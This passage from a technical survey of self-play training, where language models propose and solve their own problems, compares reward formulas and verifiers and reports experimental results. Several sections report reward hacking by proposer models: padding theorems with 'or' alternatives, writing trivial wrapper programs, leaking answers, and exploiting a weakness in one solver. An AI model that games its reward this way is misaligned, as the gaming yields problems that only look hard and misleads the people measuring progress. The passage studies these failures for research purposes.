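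Predicting outputs alone produced half of the gain, and induction tasks accounted for most of the rest. Training the model to propose problems added only 1.4 points over just asking it for them. Solving one more AIME problem raises the combined score by nearly 0.3 points, so 1.4 points is equivalent to about five problems. The researchers suggest that training the proposer may not be the most important part of the method for now.

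### What "zero data" leaves out

The name *Absolute Zero* refers to the reinforcement learning stage, in which people supplied no problems or answers. The models had already learned to predict the next word in huge amounts of human text and code during pretraining, the first stage of training. Before it wrote any problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder solved 80.5% of HumanEval+, a test of short programming tasks. People also chose the three task types and wrote the prompts, in which they asked for creative and challenging problems.

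The result for Llama-3.1-8B shows how much the method depends on this starting point. The model's combined score rose by only 3.2 points. Training the same model on human-written mathematics problems, with a method called SimpleRL, raised the score by 4.5 points. Llama improved little with either kind of problem, so the small gain was probably due more to the model than to the lack of human data.

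The model also trained on plenty of data in the ordinary sense. Each update used 64 problems of each of the three types, so 500 updates amount to 96,000 training attempts, not counting the extra attempts used to measure pass rates.

### What running a program establishes

Running a program in the executor shows what output it returns for a given input. In a deduction task, that output is the correct answer, because the program itself is the problem and there is no separate description that could be wrong. Running the program doesn't check whether the proposer's comments are accurate, how much reasoning the problem requires, or whether solving it teaches anything useful.

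In one of the abduction problems that Zhao and colleagues print, the program doesn't match the proposer's description. The proposer describes a problem requiring "deep algorithmic reasoning", in which a program rebuilds a matrix from a jumbled list. But the program uses only the length of the list, so any list of 20 items produces the required output. The solver only has to work out that the length is 20.

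The researchers ran into the same limit when they tried to make problems harder by asking the proposer to write new programs that used older ones as components. The proposer often wrote a program that called an older program g and returned g(x) unchanged. Such a program passes every check but is no harder than the old one.

Some programs also contained a variable that gave away the answer. Zhao and colleagues tried removing these variables automatically, but performance fell. It also fell when they removed comments, perhaps because the comments contained hints that made otherwise impossible problems solvable. They kept both the variables and the comments, arguing that a solver may still learn from reasoning its way to an answer it can see. The executor's result alone doesn't show whether the solver worked out an answer or copied it.

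### Proof checkers

In mathematics, a proof checker can verify proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. Both the statement and its proof are written as code, and the checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic and what has already been proved. STP, a 2025 system by Dong and Ma, uses such a checker to train a proposer that writes conjectures and a solver that tries to prove them, starting from existing theorems. According to *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (Singla, Pareek and colleagues, 2026), STP rewards conjectures that the current solver proves only occasionally.

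A proof covers every case that the statement describes, while running a program covers one input. If the checker works correctly, it never accepts a proof of a false conjecture. But a solver's failure is harder to interpret with proofs than with programs. An executor can compute the answer to a deduction problem even if the solver gets it wrong every time. If the solver fails to prove a conjecture, the conjecture may be false, or true but too difficult, and the proof checker can't determine which.

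A proved statement can also be worthless. "If a whole number is greater than 5 and less than 3, it is prime" is true because no number meets the condition. A checker would accept the proof. To avoid training on such statements, a system needs another way to judge what is worth proving.

### Verified programs

*ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) applies formal proof to programming. Its verifier is Verus, which proves properties of programs written in Rust. The proposer writes a specification, which states which inputs are permitted and what must be true of the program's output. The solver writes a program, and Verus accepts it only if it can prove that the program meets the specification for all permitted inputs.

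The weak point is the specification, because it may not fully describe the intended task. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest item of a list, but the specification only requires the result to be one of the items. Verus would accept a program that returns the first item. Yang uses a filter to reject specifications that are badly formatted, don't compile, or have empty requirements on the output. A filter of this kind could catch a requirement that is always true, but it might miss the one in the example, which does rule out some outputs.

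A specification that passes the filter joins the pool only if it differs enough from those already there and at least one of the solver's programs meets it. These conditions are stricter than the rule in *Absolute Zero*, where any program that runs can enter the store. The second condition ensures that each new specification has a known solution, but it also excludes good problems that are still too hard for the solver.

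The filter affects which proposals are used in training, but it gives no partial credit. In early experiments, Yang tried rewarding signs of progress, such as including the required parts of a specification, and the final results repeatedly got worse. When every attempt fails, partial credit makes training favour some failures over others, even though the favoured ones may be no closer to a program that Verus would accept. The early runs were not a controlled comparison, so they don't prove that partial credit hurts training.

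Reinforcement learning alone failed because the starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Coder, rarely produced anything that Verus accepted. At its success rate of 0.4%, about 97% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. Yang first had to fine-tune the model repeatedly on its own verified outputs, which raised the rate to 26.6%.

Full training then raised the share of problems solved in one attempt to 81.5% on Dafny2Verus, a set of formal programming problems. This was 15.8 points above PSV, an earlier method in which the proposer is prompted but not trained. However, the specifications used to start the training also came from Dafny2Verus. The model solved 36.2% of MBPP and 17.2% of HumanEval, which are better tests of how it handles unfamiliar specifications. The results come from single training runs of one small model.

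Yang also proves that, under certain assumptions, the pool can keep growing as new specifications build on earlier self-written ones. In the reported run, though, the proposer always started from the original, human-selected specifications, so the run doesn't test whether the model can keep building on specifications it wrote itself.

### Environments that produce many problems

In *Learning to Build the Environment*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) have the model write environments, pieces of code that can each produce as many problems as the training needs, whereas a program, a conjecture or a specification is one problem. Their system, EvoEnv, starts with ten example environments. Each environment generates a random case, computes a reference answer, turns the case into a written question and scores the solver's response. A simple one generates a list of numbers, sorts it with Python's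 built-in function, gives the solver the same list to sort and compares the results.

This approach relies on tasks that are easier to program than to do by hand. A model may write a correct sorting program but still make mistakes when it sorts a long list in words. Other tasks are hard to solve but easy to check. In one example, the solver must choose numbers from 3, 4, 8, 10 and 13 that add up to 21. The scorer only has to add up the chosen numbers, so it can accept either 8 and 13 or 3, 8 and 10.

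Shi and colleagues put each proposed environment through five levels of automatic tests:

1. The code must have the required structure.
2. It must run with several random starting values and difficulty settings.
3. The same starting value must always give the same problem and answer.
4. Different starting values and difficulty settings must give different problems.
5. The scorer must accept the reference answer and reject altered or badly formatted ones, and the answer must not leak out.

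Once an environment is in the pool, its code is fixed, so the reference answers stay the same even if the solver's answers change. But the tests don't establish that the code matches the written question. Suppose the sorting environment removes repeated numbers before sorting, but the written question is just to sort the list. With ten random numbers between 0 and 99, about 37% of lists contain a repeat, and on those the scorer would reject the correct answer. The environment could still pass all five levels, because its reference answers agree with its own scorer.

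EvoEnv also tests the solver on eight problems from each environment and excludes environments where it always or never succeeds. This wouldn't reliably catch the mistake either, because a solver that sorted perfectly would score about 63%, and the environment would look moderately difficult. The error would also affect every batch of problems drawn from that environment, whereas a wrong answer to a single stored problem affects only that problem.

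To catch such mismatches, the model reviews the code three times, along with sample problems, reference answers and scoring results. A single rejection keeps the environment out of the pool. The verdict doesn't change the proposer's reward, so training doesn't directly encourage the model to write code that passes the review. But the same model wrote the code, and it may overlook the same mistake all three times. Shi and colleagues report high agreement with a stronger outside model, which makes the review more credible but doesn't prove its verdicts correct.

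Unlike ANCORA, EvoEnv gives graded rewards for partly valid proposals. The proposer loses a full point for code without the required structure, and the penalty shrinks as the code passes more tests. The two approaches aren't easy to compare because the papers use different models and tasks.

EvoEnv raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model already trained extensively in reasoning, from 72.4% to 74.8%. Training the same model on either fixed public problems or fixed environments written by people lowered its average. The gain is small, but the comparison suggests that new environments can help a model that no longer benefits from existing training problems.

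### Verifiers that measure effort

All of these verifiers check answers, but Singla and colleagues use one that also measures how much work a problem takes. Their problems are mixed-integer linear programs. The task is to find the cheapest plan that meets a set of constraints, with some quantities restricted to whole numbers. For example, a problem might involve choosing which warehouses to open and which customers each should supply. SCIP, a conventional solver that doesn't learn, searches for the cheapest plan and reports how many branches it explored. The proposer is the only language model in the setup, and it gets a higher reward for problems that require a longer search.

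The solver can establish that a problem has a valid plan and a finite best cost. Its effort is a less reliable measure of difficulty, because a clumsy formulation can make an easy problem slow to solve. Suppose a warehouse can supply customers only if it is open. A formulation can enforce this by limiting the total supply to M times a variable that is 1 if the warehouse is open and 0 if it is closed. If M is far larger than necessary, the solver's first rough calculation can set this variable to a fraction close to 0 and still use the warehouse fully. The first estimate of the cost is then far too low, although the actual decision hasn't changed.

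The reward therefore counts only the difficulty that remains after SCIP has simplified the problem and tightened its first estimate. Formulations that tie many quantities to one variable in this way earn no reward. Problems close to the requested size earn a higher reward, since making a problem longer is an easy way to create more work.

A problem could still be hard only because of a weakness specific to SCIP. Singla and colleagues checked this by solving the generated problems with two other solvers not used in training, HiGHS and Gurobi. With Gemma-4-12B as the proposer, training increased the median number of search branches in SCIP by 1.7 to 5 times on warehouse problems, and the trained models' problems were also harder than the original models' for both other solvers.

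## Rewarding the proposer for problems of the right difficulty

SCIP reports how hard a problem was to solve, but most verifiers return only pass or fail. Most systems therefore judge a proposed problem by how often the solver answers it correctly. A learnability reward is computed from the solver's pass rate and gives the proposer zero for problems that the solver always or never solves.

### Three formulas

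Let p be the pass rate on one problem. The rule in *Absolute Zero* is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1 \\ 1 - p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a reward that peaks at one half:

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\,p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

A third candidate is the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, p(1 − p), which LILO uses to choose among existing problems.

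| Pass rate | *Absolute Zero* | R-Zero | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.109 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives its highest reward, 0.875, to a problem solved once in eight attempts, the hardest that still counts as solved, although they write that it most rewards tasks of "moderate difficulty". If no attempt succeeds, the reward drops to zero, whereas the other two formulas approach zero gradually.

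Huang and colleagues justify their peak with a bound from earlier work. Under this bound, the distance between the current solver and an optimal one is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β is a constant of the training method. This lower bound is largest at p = 1/2, but that doesn't mean the distance itself is largest there, or that training would reduce it fastest there.

The argument also assumes that p is the probability of a correct answer, but in R-Zero p is the share of the solver's ten answers that match the majority vote. That share can't fall below one in ten, so a question that gets ten different answers still receives a reward of 0.2. R-Zero then subtracts a penalty for near-copies. If a quarter of the questions in a batch are similar to each other, each of them loses 0.25.

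### What eight attempts can measure

The chance failures that affect LILO's estimates also affect the proposer's reward. If a problem has a true pass rate of 5%, all eight attempts fail 66% of the time, and the proposer receives 0, just as it would for an impossible problem. In most of the other cases exactly one attempt succeeds, and the proposer receives 0.875 under the *Absolute Zero* rule. The proposer can therefore receive very different rewards for equally good problems, and its reward is sparse for the same reason as the solver's.

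With n attempts, the *Absolute Zero* reward averages

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = (1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

The second term removes the cases with no success, which would otherwise count as a reward of 1. For a 5% problem and eight attempts, the average reward is 0.95 − 0.66, or 0.29. The highest average, 0.65, occurs at a true pass rate of about 26%. The rule favours fairly moderate difficulty only because eight attempts often miss a rare success. More attempts would measure the pass rate more accurately and push the proposer towards harder problems, moving the peak to 17% with 16 attempts and to about 6% with 64.

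The two other formulas are less sensitive to chance. If a verifier checked the answers, R-Zero's formula would give the problem with a true pass rate of 5% an average reward of 0.10, compared with 0.73 for a problem with a true pass rate of 50%. With the variance formula, estimating the pass rate from eight attempts multiplies every problem's average reward by 7/8, which leaves the ranking of the problems unchanged.

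### Middling problems that teach little

A pass rate shows how often attempts fail, but not why. Suppose the problem is to find the second-smallest item of [1, 1, 2], and half of the attempts answer 1 and half answer 2. R-Zero's formula gives this problem the maximum reward, but the solver can learn from it only which reading of the question the answer key follows.

The proposer can also get a high reward for a problem with a wrong answer key. If the solver makes the same mistake in one attempt out of eight, the *Absolute Zero* formula gives a reward of 0.875, although that system's executor rules out wrong keys in output-prediction tasks. Huang and colleagues point out that low agreement among the solver's answers is often a sign of an ambiguous or badly posed question.

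Tedious problems are harder to rule out because they are valid problems. A solver that executes each iteration of a simple loop correctly 99.5% of the time will complete 200 iterations correctly about 37% of the time (0.995²⁰⁰), and 415 iterations about 12.5% of the time. A proposer could therefore reach almost any pass rate by changing the number of iterations. If the solver halved its error rate, doubling the number of iterations would restore the old pass rate. The proposer could keep earning reward this way while the solver only became more reliable at a skill it already had.

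For this reason some systems, including *CompassPlay*, reward the proposer for its effect on the solver instead of for difficulty.

### Theorems padded with alternatives

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained long enough to see a proposer exploit a difficulty reward. They wanted to prove as many of 3,323 theorems in Lean as possible, starting from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs. The proposer reads each theorem still unproved and writes a simpler, related one. The solver attempts every theorem, old and new, eight times. For each new theorem, the proposer's reward is one minus the solver's pass rate, but it is zero if the solver never proves the theorem or if the pass rate is among the highest 30% in the batch.

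The full system multiplies this reward by a score from a third role, the Guide, which is another copy of the model. The Guide judges whether the new theorem is cleanly stated and relevant to the unproved one. Bailey and colleagues also ran the system without the Guide. After about 4 million outputs, the proposer in that run began to write theorems with long conclusions made of many alternatives joined by "or". Such theorems made up less than 10% of the original set but over 80% of the proposer's later output, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the original length.

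This trick is easy because "A or B" is true whenever either part is true, so adding alternatives to a true theorem never makes it false. The added alternatives probably make the theorem harder to read and prove, which lowers the pass rate without bringing it to zero.

Without the Guide, the proposer produced far more problems that the solver could train on, but the solver proved slightly fewer of the original theorems. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and estimate that the share of theorems proved would eventually level off at 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This difference of 1.6 points is only a little larger than the 1.1-point change in the estimate when they refitted the curve to part of the data.

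Another version removed the Guide and also stopped showing the proposer an unproved theorem. The proposer still wrote many difficult problems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems. Showing the proposer an unproved theorem therefore mattered more than the Guide did.

The Guide also depended on people to spot flaws in the problems. Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, read the problems it produced, and wrote instructions for the Guide to give lower scores to problems with the flaws they found. The Guide doesn't learn during training, and they expect it would need to for the hardest theorems.

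Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, study the same tendency towards needlessly complicated theorems. They model theorems as points in a network and show that the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially if the network is well connected and the proposer moves through it by a certain kind of random walk. The proof relies on assumptions about what a trained solver can prove, which real models may not meet. They also propose a diversity measure to steer the proposer towards more fundamental theorems.

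A proposer can also lose its reward because of changes in the solver. Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, which compares attempts within a group as GRPO does. The solver soon gave almost the same response on every attempt at a problem, so its pass rates clustered at 0 and 1. This left the proposer without rewards, so it stopped learning, and the system ended up no better than CISPO without a proposer. In the main experiments, they avoided this by updating the solver only on correct proofs of theorems it proved in at most half of its attempts.

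### Is it worth training the proposer?

Several experiments compare a trained proposer with an untrained one. The scores below are percentages, averaged over programming and mathematics tests for *Absolute Zero* and over mathematics tests for R-Zero.

| System | Starting model | Untrained proposer | Trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | Qwen2.5-7B | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.0 | 49.9 |
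| R-Zero | Qwen3-8B-Base | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker-3B | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker-8B | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Training the proposer helped every time, usually by one or two points. Qwen3-4B-Base gained almost five, but Huang and colleagues elsewhere give its final score as 49.1, so a one-point difference may not mean much. The two untrained proposers also differ slightly. In *Absolute Zero* the solver and proposer share parameters, so training the solver still changes the problems the model writes, whereas the untrained proposer in R-Zero stays fixed.

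Bailey and colleagues also tested a frozen proposer. Over a long run, the solver proved more theorems than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but fewer than with a trained proposer, even one that exploited its reward by padding its theorems with alternatives. As the solver improved, it mastered the problems the frozen proposer could write, so fewer useful ones remained. Training was much shorter in *Absolute Zero*, which may partly explain why training the proposer helped only a little there.

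Chae, Alam and Rastogi, in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, changed the formula instead. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with the *Absolute Zero* method but used the R-Zero formula for the proposer. Final validation accuracy was 2% lower. They infer that R-Zero's gains come from other parts of that system. A single comparison with such a small difference doesn't show that either formula is better, but it suggests the choice matters less than the first table in this section implies. Estimation noise could be one reason, since it moves the two peaks closer together, from 12.5% and 50% to 26% and 50%.

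Chae and colleagues also froze the proposer while training a 3-billion-parameter model, but they report only that entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, fell less than in normal training. They call the proposer the critical component for improvement, but their experiments don't test that claim, and the 1.4-point gain in *Absolute Zero* suggests a smaller role.

Their evidence that the proposer writes harder problems over time is better. They collected 800 output-prediction problems from different stages of training and had both the original 7B model and the trained one attempt each problem eight times. The later problems had lower pass rates and longer answers. But longer loops would also lower pass rates and lengthen answers, so the trend doesn't show that the later problems require deeper reasoning.

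### One model or two

R-Zero starts with two copies of the same model and alternates between training them, whereas *Absolute Zero* updates one shared model on both rewards together. R-Zero updates the proposer five times while the solver stays fixed, then updates the solver fifteen times on questions from the fixed proposer.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with R-Zero in two ways, using separate models for the two roles or one shared model. With separate models, the average mathematics score rose for three rounds, to 49.1%, and then fell to 46.5% in the fourth. With a shared model, it peaked at 47.3% after the first round and had dropped to 43.9% by the fourth. The shared model's majority votes were also less accurate from the start, which they attribute to overconfidence about questions the model wrote itself. *Absolute Zero* avoids that problem by checking answers with an executor,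 so the result may not apply to it.

Sharing parameters could have another drawback. Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that learning to write problems and learning to solve them may interfere with each other, and that this might be why training the proposer helped so little.

Researchers must choose separately whether to update the roles together or in turn. When the roles alternate, the solver stays fixed for the proposer's five updates, so a change in the proposer's reward reflects a change in its questions. But the questions can become outdated during the solver's fifteen updates, since one that it answers half the time at the start may be easy by the end. Joint updates keep the difficulty estimates current, but the solver changes at every step. Huang and colleagues varied only whether the roles shared parameters, so their experiment doesn't show which order works better. Bailey and colleagues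 used separate models and updated both in every round.

### Effort on a fixed scale

A learnability reward depends on the current solver, so a high reward late in training doesn't mean the same as a high reward early on. Singla and colleagues contrast this relative difficulty with the effort of a conventional optimisation solver, which stays the same throughout training. Their measure of hardness is

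$$H = 0.25\,\min\!\left(\frac{g}{0.10},\,1\right) + 0.75\,\min\!\left(\frac{\log N}{\log 5000},\,1\right)$$

Here N is the number of branches that SCIP explores, and g is the relative gap between the best cost and SCIP's tightened estimate. For the smallest warehouse problems in the evaluation, the medians for the untrained Gemma-4-12B were 22 branches and a gap of 1.8%, giving a hardness of 0.32. After training, they were 109 branches and 3.0%, giving 0.49. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of N adds about 0.06 to the hardness, up to the cap of 5,000 branches.

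Hardness makes up 70% of the reward for a valid problem, and the rest depends on the problem's size and how much its structure differs from others in the group. When Singla and colleagues increased the weight on hardness and removed the reward for differing structure, Qwen3.5-4B wrote warehouse problems that needed 11 to 32 times as many branches as the original model's, but the problems were more alike.

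This reward can be sparse as well. When Gemma-4-12B trained on large problems from the beginning, more and more of its outputs hit the length limit and scored zero, and the researchers stopped the run early. Training succeeded when they started with smaller problems and increased the size in stages.

A fixed scale doesn't prevent exploitation either. In one test, Singla and colleagues used HiGHS as the training solver and measured difficulty before the tightening step. The proposer learned to write problems that kept HiGHS searching but were often easy for other solvers. SCIP and Gurobi solved between a third and over half of them without any search, while HiGHS solved at most 6% that way. SCIP typically needed eight to ten times as many branches when its tightening step was switched off. Much of the apparent difficulty therefore came from a weakness in HiGHS.

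In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues also tried fixed measures, adding standard scores for code complexity to the proposer's reward, and found that they helped little. A fixed measure can't adjust to the model being trained. A problem that takes SCIP 5,000 branches counts as equally hard whether a language model would find it trivial or hopeless. Singla and colleagues didn't train a language model to solve their problems, so their results show that a proposer can learn to write problems that are hard for an optimisation program, but not that a model would learn more from the harder ones.

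## Rewarding the proposer for the solver's measured progress

Training a solver on a set of problems and testing it afterwards is a direct way to find out whether the problems teach it anything. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of that test as the proposer's reward. Its system, SOAR, has a collection of real mathematics problems that the solver almost never gets right. The proposer earns a reward only if training on the proposer's problems improves the solver's accuracy on the real ones.

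### Training inside training

SOAR starts with two copies of one model, a proposer with parameters φ and a solver with parameters θ. The goal is

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\pi_\phi}\left[R\big(\theta'(X),\, D_{\text{train}}\big)\right], \qquad \theta'(X) = \text{RL-update}(\theta, X)$$

Here X is a set of problems that the proposer writes, θ′(X) is the solver after reinforcement learning on X, and R is that solver's performance on D_train, the hard problems with known answers. Solving this exactly would require tracing how each of the proposer's parameters affects every update of the solver. Sundaram and colleagues instead treat the solver's training as a black box that returns a single number, and train the proposer with RLOO, using that number as the reward.

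One step goes as follows:

1. The proposer writes 256 problems with answers, which the system divides into four sets of 64.
2. Four copies of the current solver train on each set for ten updates.
3. Each trained copy attempts 64 hard problems drawn from D_train. Its score is its accuracy minus that of the current solver.
4. The average of the four scores is the reward for the set, and all 64 problems in the set share it.
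5. The solver returns to its earlier state, and the proposer is updated towards the sets that scored best.

Suppose the current solver gets one of the 64 hard problems right, and the four copies trained on one set get 2, 1, 3 and 2. The copies average two, a gain of one problem, or 1.6 percentage points. SOAR averages over four copies because rewards are this small throughout and chance differences between training runs are of similar size. Every problem in a set gets the same reward, so a worthless problem in a good set is rewarded as much as the problems that helped.

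If the solver always returned to its original state, the proposer would never have to adapt to a better one. SOAR therefore promotes an improved solver when the average reward over the last three steps exceeds one percentage point. It finds the problem set with the highest reward and, among the solver copies trained on that set, chooses the one with the median score as the new starting point. Later rewards measure improvement over this copy. In one run, the reward rose until a promotion at about step 27, fell, and rose again to a second promotion at about step 86. No run had more than four promotions. Over a run, the problems shifted from word problems and basic formulas to short exercises in algebra and calculus.

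SOAR's proposer never sees the hard problems. Its prompt only suggests areas of mathematics and specifies a format. When the researchers included example problems in early trials, the proposer often copied them. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) describes a related danger in a tutoring system called TutorRL. The student is tested on the same problem with the tutor's words still in view, so the easiest way for the tutor to earn its reward is to give away the answer. SOAR's proposer can't do this because it isn't shown the problems used to test the solver.

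SOAR has no verifier for the self-written problems. The proposer writes both the questions and the answers, and the system discards only those in the wrong format. The known answers to the hard problems are the only outside check, but they are enough to make the proposer's reward grounded, meaning that it depends on something other than the model's own judgments.

### Results on problems with no success in 128 attempts

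The experiments, more than 600 runs, used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Sundaram and colleagues had the model attempt each problem from three mathematics collections 128 times and kept the problems it never solved. This left 719 problems from MATH, 1,428 from HARP and 316 from OlympiadBench, which they split evenly into training and test problems. They took the MATH problems from its official test set because the model scored 60% on the official training set and only 37% on the test set, a sign that it had already seen some of the problems in the official training set.

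The table gives pass@32, the probability that at least one of 32 attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the test problems. Each row after the first gives the result for a fresh copy of the model trained on the hard training problems, alone or with extra problems.

| Training problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
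| Hard problems only, 128 attempts per group | 12.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Hard problems and SOAR's problems | 18.9% | 12.3% | 10.6% or 12.0% |
| Hard problems and 6,750 human-written ones | 22.0% | 16.2% | 13.1% |

The untrained model scores above zero because some of these problems have a small but nonzero pass rate. At 0.25%, for example, the model will probably fail 128 times in a row, yet its pass@32 is nearly 8%. Sundaram and colleagues give a similar calculation in a summary of their work.

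Training on SOAR's problems, between 128 and 256 per run, raised pass@32 by 9.3 points on MATH and 4.2 on HARP compared with training on the hard problems alone. These gains are about 75% and 50% of those from adding the 6,750 human-written problems. SOAR never trained on OlympiadBench, and the two figures there come from problems it wrote while training on MATH and HARP respectively. Single-attempt accuracy remained very low, rising from 0.5% to 1.7% on MATH and from 0.4% to 0.7% on HARP.

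A much smaller set of human problems did about as well as the large one on MATH. With 128 problems drawn at random from the MATH training set, pass@32 was 21.8% on MATH and 11.9% on HARP. SOAR roughly matched these results on HARP and fell somewhat short on MATH.

The row with 128 attempts per group tests whether extra computation alone explains the gain. Ordinary training used 32 attempts, and quadrupling them added only 2.8 points on MATH. But a SOAR run took 48 to 60 hours on 32 graphics processors, whereas an ordinary training run took about 12 hours on eight. SOAR therefore used 16 to 20 times as much processor time as ordinary training, so the control with four times the attempts doesn't match it. The control's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points. Still, longer training is unlikely to close the gap, because accuracy fell in the later stages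 of training on the hard problems alone.

The proposer had much of its ability before SOAR trained it. Problems written by the untrained model also helped some solvers, but less reliably, and on OlympiadBench the results for trained and untrained proposers largely overlapped. The training didn't make the proposer better at solving the hard MATH problems itself. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that writing useful practice problems and solving hard ones are largely separate abilities.

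### Measured progress against difficulty

To compare SOAR with a learnability reward, the researchers trained three proposers on a version of the *Absolute Zero* formula. Problems from these proposers raised average pass@32 to 14.1% on MATH and 9.6% on HARP, while new problems sampled from SOAR's trained proposers raised it to 19.1% and 11.2%. The three proposers trained with the learnability reward varied widely. Some wrote very effective problems, but solvers trained on problems from one of them made little or no progress on any of the three collections.

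Sundaram and colleagues also measured the variety of the problems with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct concepts in a set. For 128 problems, the score ranges from 1, if all are identical, to 128, if they have nothing in common. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, judged whether each problem was well-posed and whether its answer was correct.

| Source of the problems | Distinct concepts | Well-posed | Correct answer |
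|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained proposer | 34.9 | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| Proposer trained on difficulty | 10.8 | 63.5% | 55.5% |
| SOAR's trained proposer | 32.0 (MATH), 34.7 (HARP) | 70.0% | 36.5% |
| SOAR's problems that led to promotions | 28.3 | 64.6% | 32.8% |

These figures come from the paper's tables, and its text gives slightly different values for some of them. The difficulty reward, which can keep rewarding one kind of problem, reduced the variety of the proposer's problems by about 70%. Repetition should earn less under SOAR, since 64 near-copies are unlikely to help with a varied collection of hard problems.

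The comparison could have been more favourable to difficulty rewards. R-Zero penalises near-copies and *Absolute Zero* checks answers with an executor, but these three proposers had neither safeguard. To match SOAR, they also received the average reward for a set of 64 problems, even though a pass rate is available for each problem. The experiment is good evidence that a difficulty reward without safeguards is unreliable, but it doesn't test whether measured progress would beat a difficulty reward that had them.

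### How problems with wrong answers can help

Only 32.8% of the problems that led to promotions had a fully correct answer. About a third of these problems were not well-posed, and only half of the well-posed ones came with the right answer. Difficulty-trained proposers wrote problems that were correct more often but helped less. The conference abstract of *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* concludes that the structure and well-posedness of questions matter more for learning progress than correct solutions do.

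Part of the explanation may be that many wrong answers have no effect. Suppose the proposer asks for the sum of the first ten odd numbers and gives the answer as 90 instead of 100. If none of the solver's 32 attempts arrives at 90, they all count as wrong, and the problem has no effect on training. If two attempts reach 90 by mistake, training reinforces the mistake. The harm from a wrong answer therefore depends on how often the solver makes the same error. Arithmetic errors accounted for 25% of the problems that led to promotions, and a solver often won't repeat a random miscalculation.

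SOAR's solver also receives a small reward for putting its final answer in the required box, even if the answer is wrong. The solver can therefore still learn the format from a problem written with a bad answer. Learning the format can't explain the gain over direct training, which gives the same reward for using the box.

The evidence shows that a set of problems with mostly wrong answers can be useful in a short phase of training alongside real problems. Correctness may still matter, since nobody retrained with the wrong answers corrected or those problems removed. Well-posedness doesn't explain the advantage over difficulty-trained proposers, because the rates of well-posed problems were almost the same, at 64.6% and 63.5%. Variety is a more likely explanation, but no experiment changed it on its own. One language model produced all the labels and may have misjudged some of the problems.

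SOAR has been tried on only one model, which has 3 billion parameters. It needs hundreds of hard problems with known answers, which take people the most effort to write, although it needs no easier ones. Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026), in *GASP*, add that a reward based on improvement can be sparse and noisy when the target problems are extremely hard. If none of the trained solvers gets any of the 64 test problems right, all four sets get a reward of zero and the proposer learns nothing, just as a solver learns nothing when all its attempts fail.

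### Predicting progress from gradients

SOAR needs extra compute because it trains solvers just to score the proposer. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a problem's effect on the solver without a separate training run. Its proposer reads a passage from a science textbook and writes a question with an answer. A development set of 800 questions with known answers, taken from the science part of the SuperGPQA test, represents what the solver should get better at.

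Let J(θ) be the solver's accuracy on the target questions. For a small change Δθ in its parameters,

$$J(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx J(\theta) + \nabla J(\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

The gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction in which the accuracy rises fastest. With the simplest training rule, Δθ is an average of the changes that the individual problems call for, so the last term splits into one contribution per problem. INFUSER turns this contribution into a score for a problem q:

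$$s(q) = \cos\big(\nabla J(\theta),\, \Gamma(q)\big)$$

Γ(q) is the direction in which the solver's training algorithm would move the parameters after practice on q alone. The cosine is positive if practice on q would improve the solver on the development questions, zero if the two directions are unrelated, and negative if practice on q would make the solver worse on those questions. Chen and colleagues estimate both directions from eight attempts per question and use the score as the proposer's reward. The solver never trains on the development questions.

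These scores are noisy, and dividing by the spread within a group, as GRPO does, would magnify chance differences between nearly equal scores. Chen and colleagues therefore add the average spread across the batch to the divisor, so that groups with little variation have less influence on the update. Dividing by either spread alone gave results only slightly better than those of an untrained proposer.

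The main experiments used Qwen3-8B-Base. Averaged over three runs, its accuracy rose from 34.4% to 40.6% on general reasoning and from 26.1% to 31.5% on mathematics and physics. The researchers also trained solvers on problems from other sources, with one run per source. The table gives gains over the starting model in percentage points.

| What the solver trained on | Mathematics and physics | General reasoning |
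|---|---|---|
| Problems from an untrained 8B proposer | +2.6 | +6.0 |
| Problems from an untrained 32B proposer | +3.3 | +7.5 |
| The 800 development questions themselves | +6.1 | +5.8 |
| Problems from INFUSER's trained proposer | +7.2 | +7.2 |

Training the proposer made a large difference in mathematics, where the 8B proposer also did better than an untrained model four times its size. The third row, where the solver trained directly on the development questions, is a harder test for INFUSER because it tests whether the proposer is needed at all. That solver memorised heavily, scoring 86.5% on those 800 questions but only 38.4% on 9,038 others from the same source. INFUSER's solver scored 39.2% on the others, less than a point higher. Its advantage in mathematics and physics was about one point, which is less than the standard deviation of 2.8 points across the main runs. One of those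 runs had converged on short answers of about 800 tokens and did much worse than the other two. Mixing in mathematics problems with verified answers prevented this but slightly reduced performance in other subjects.

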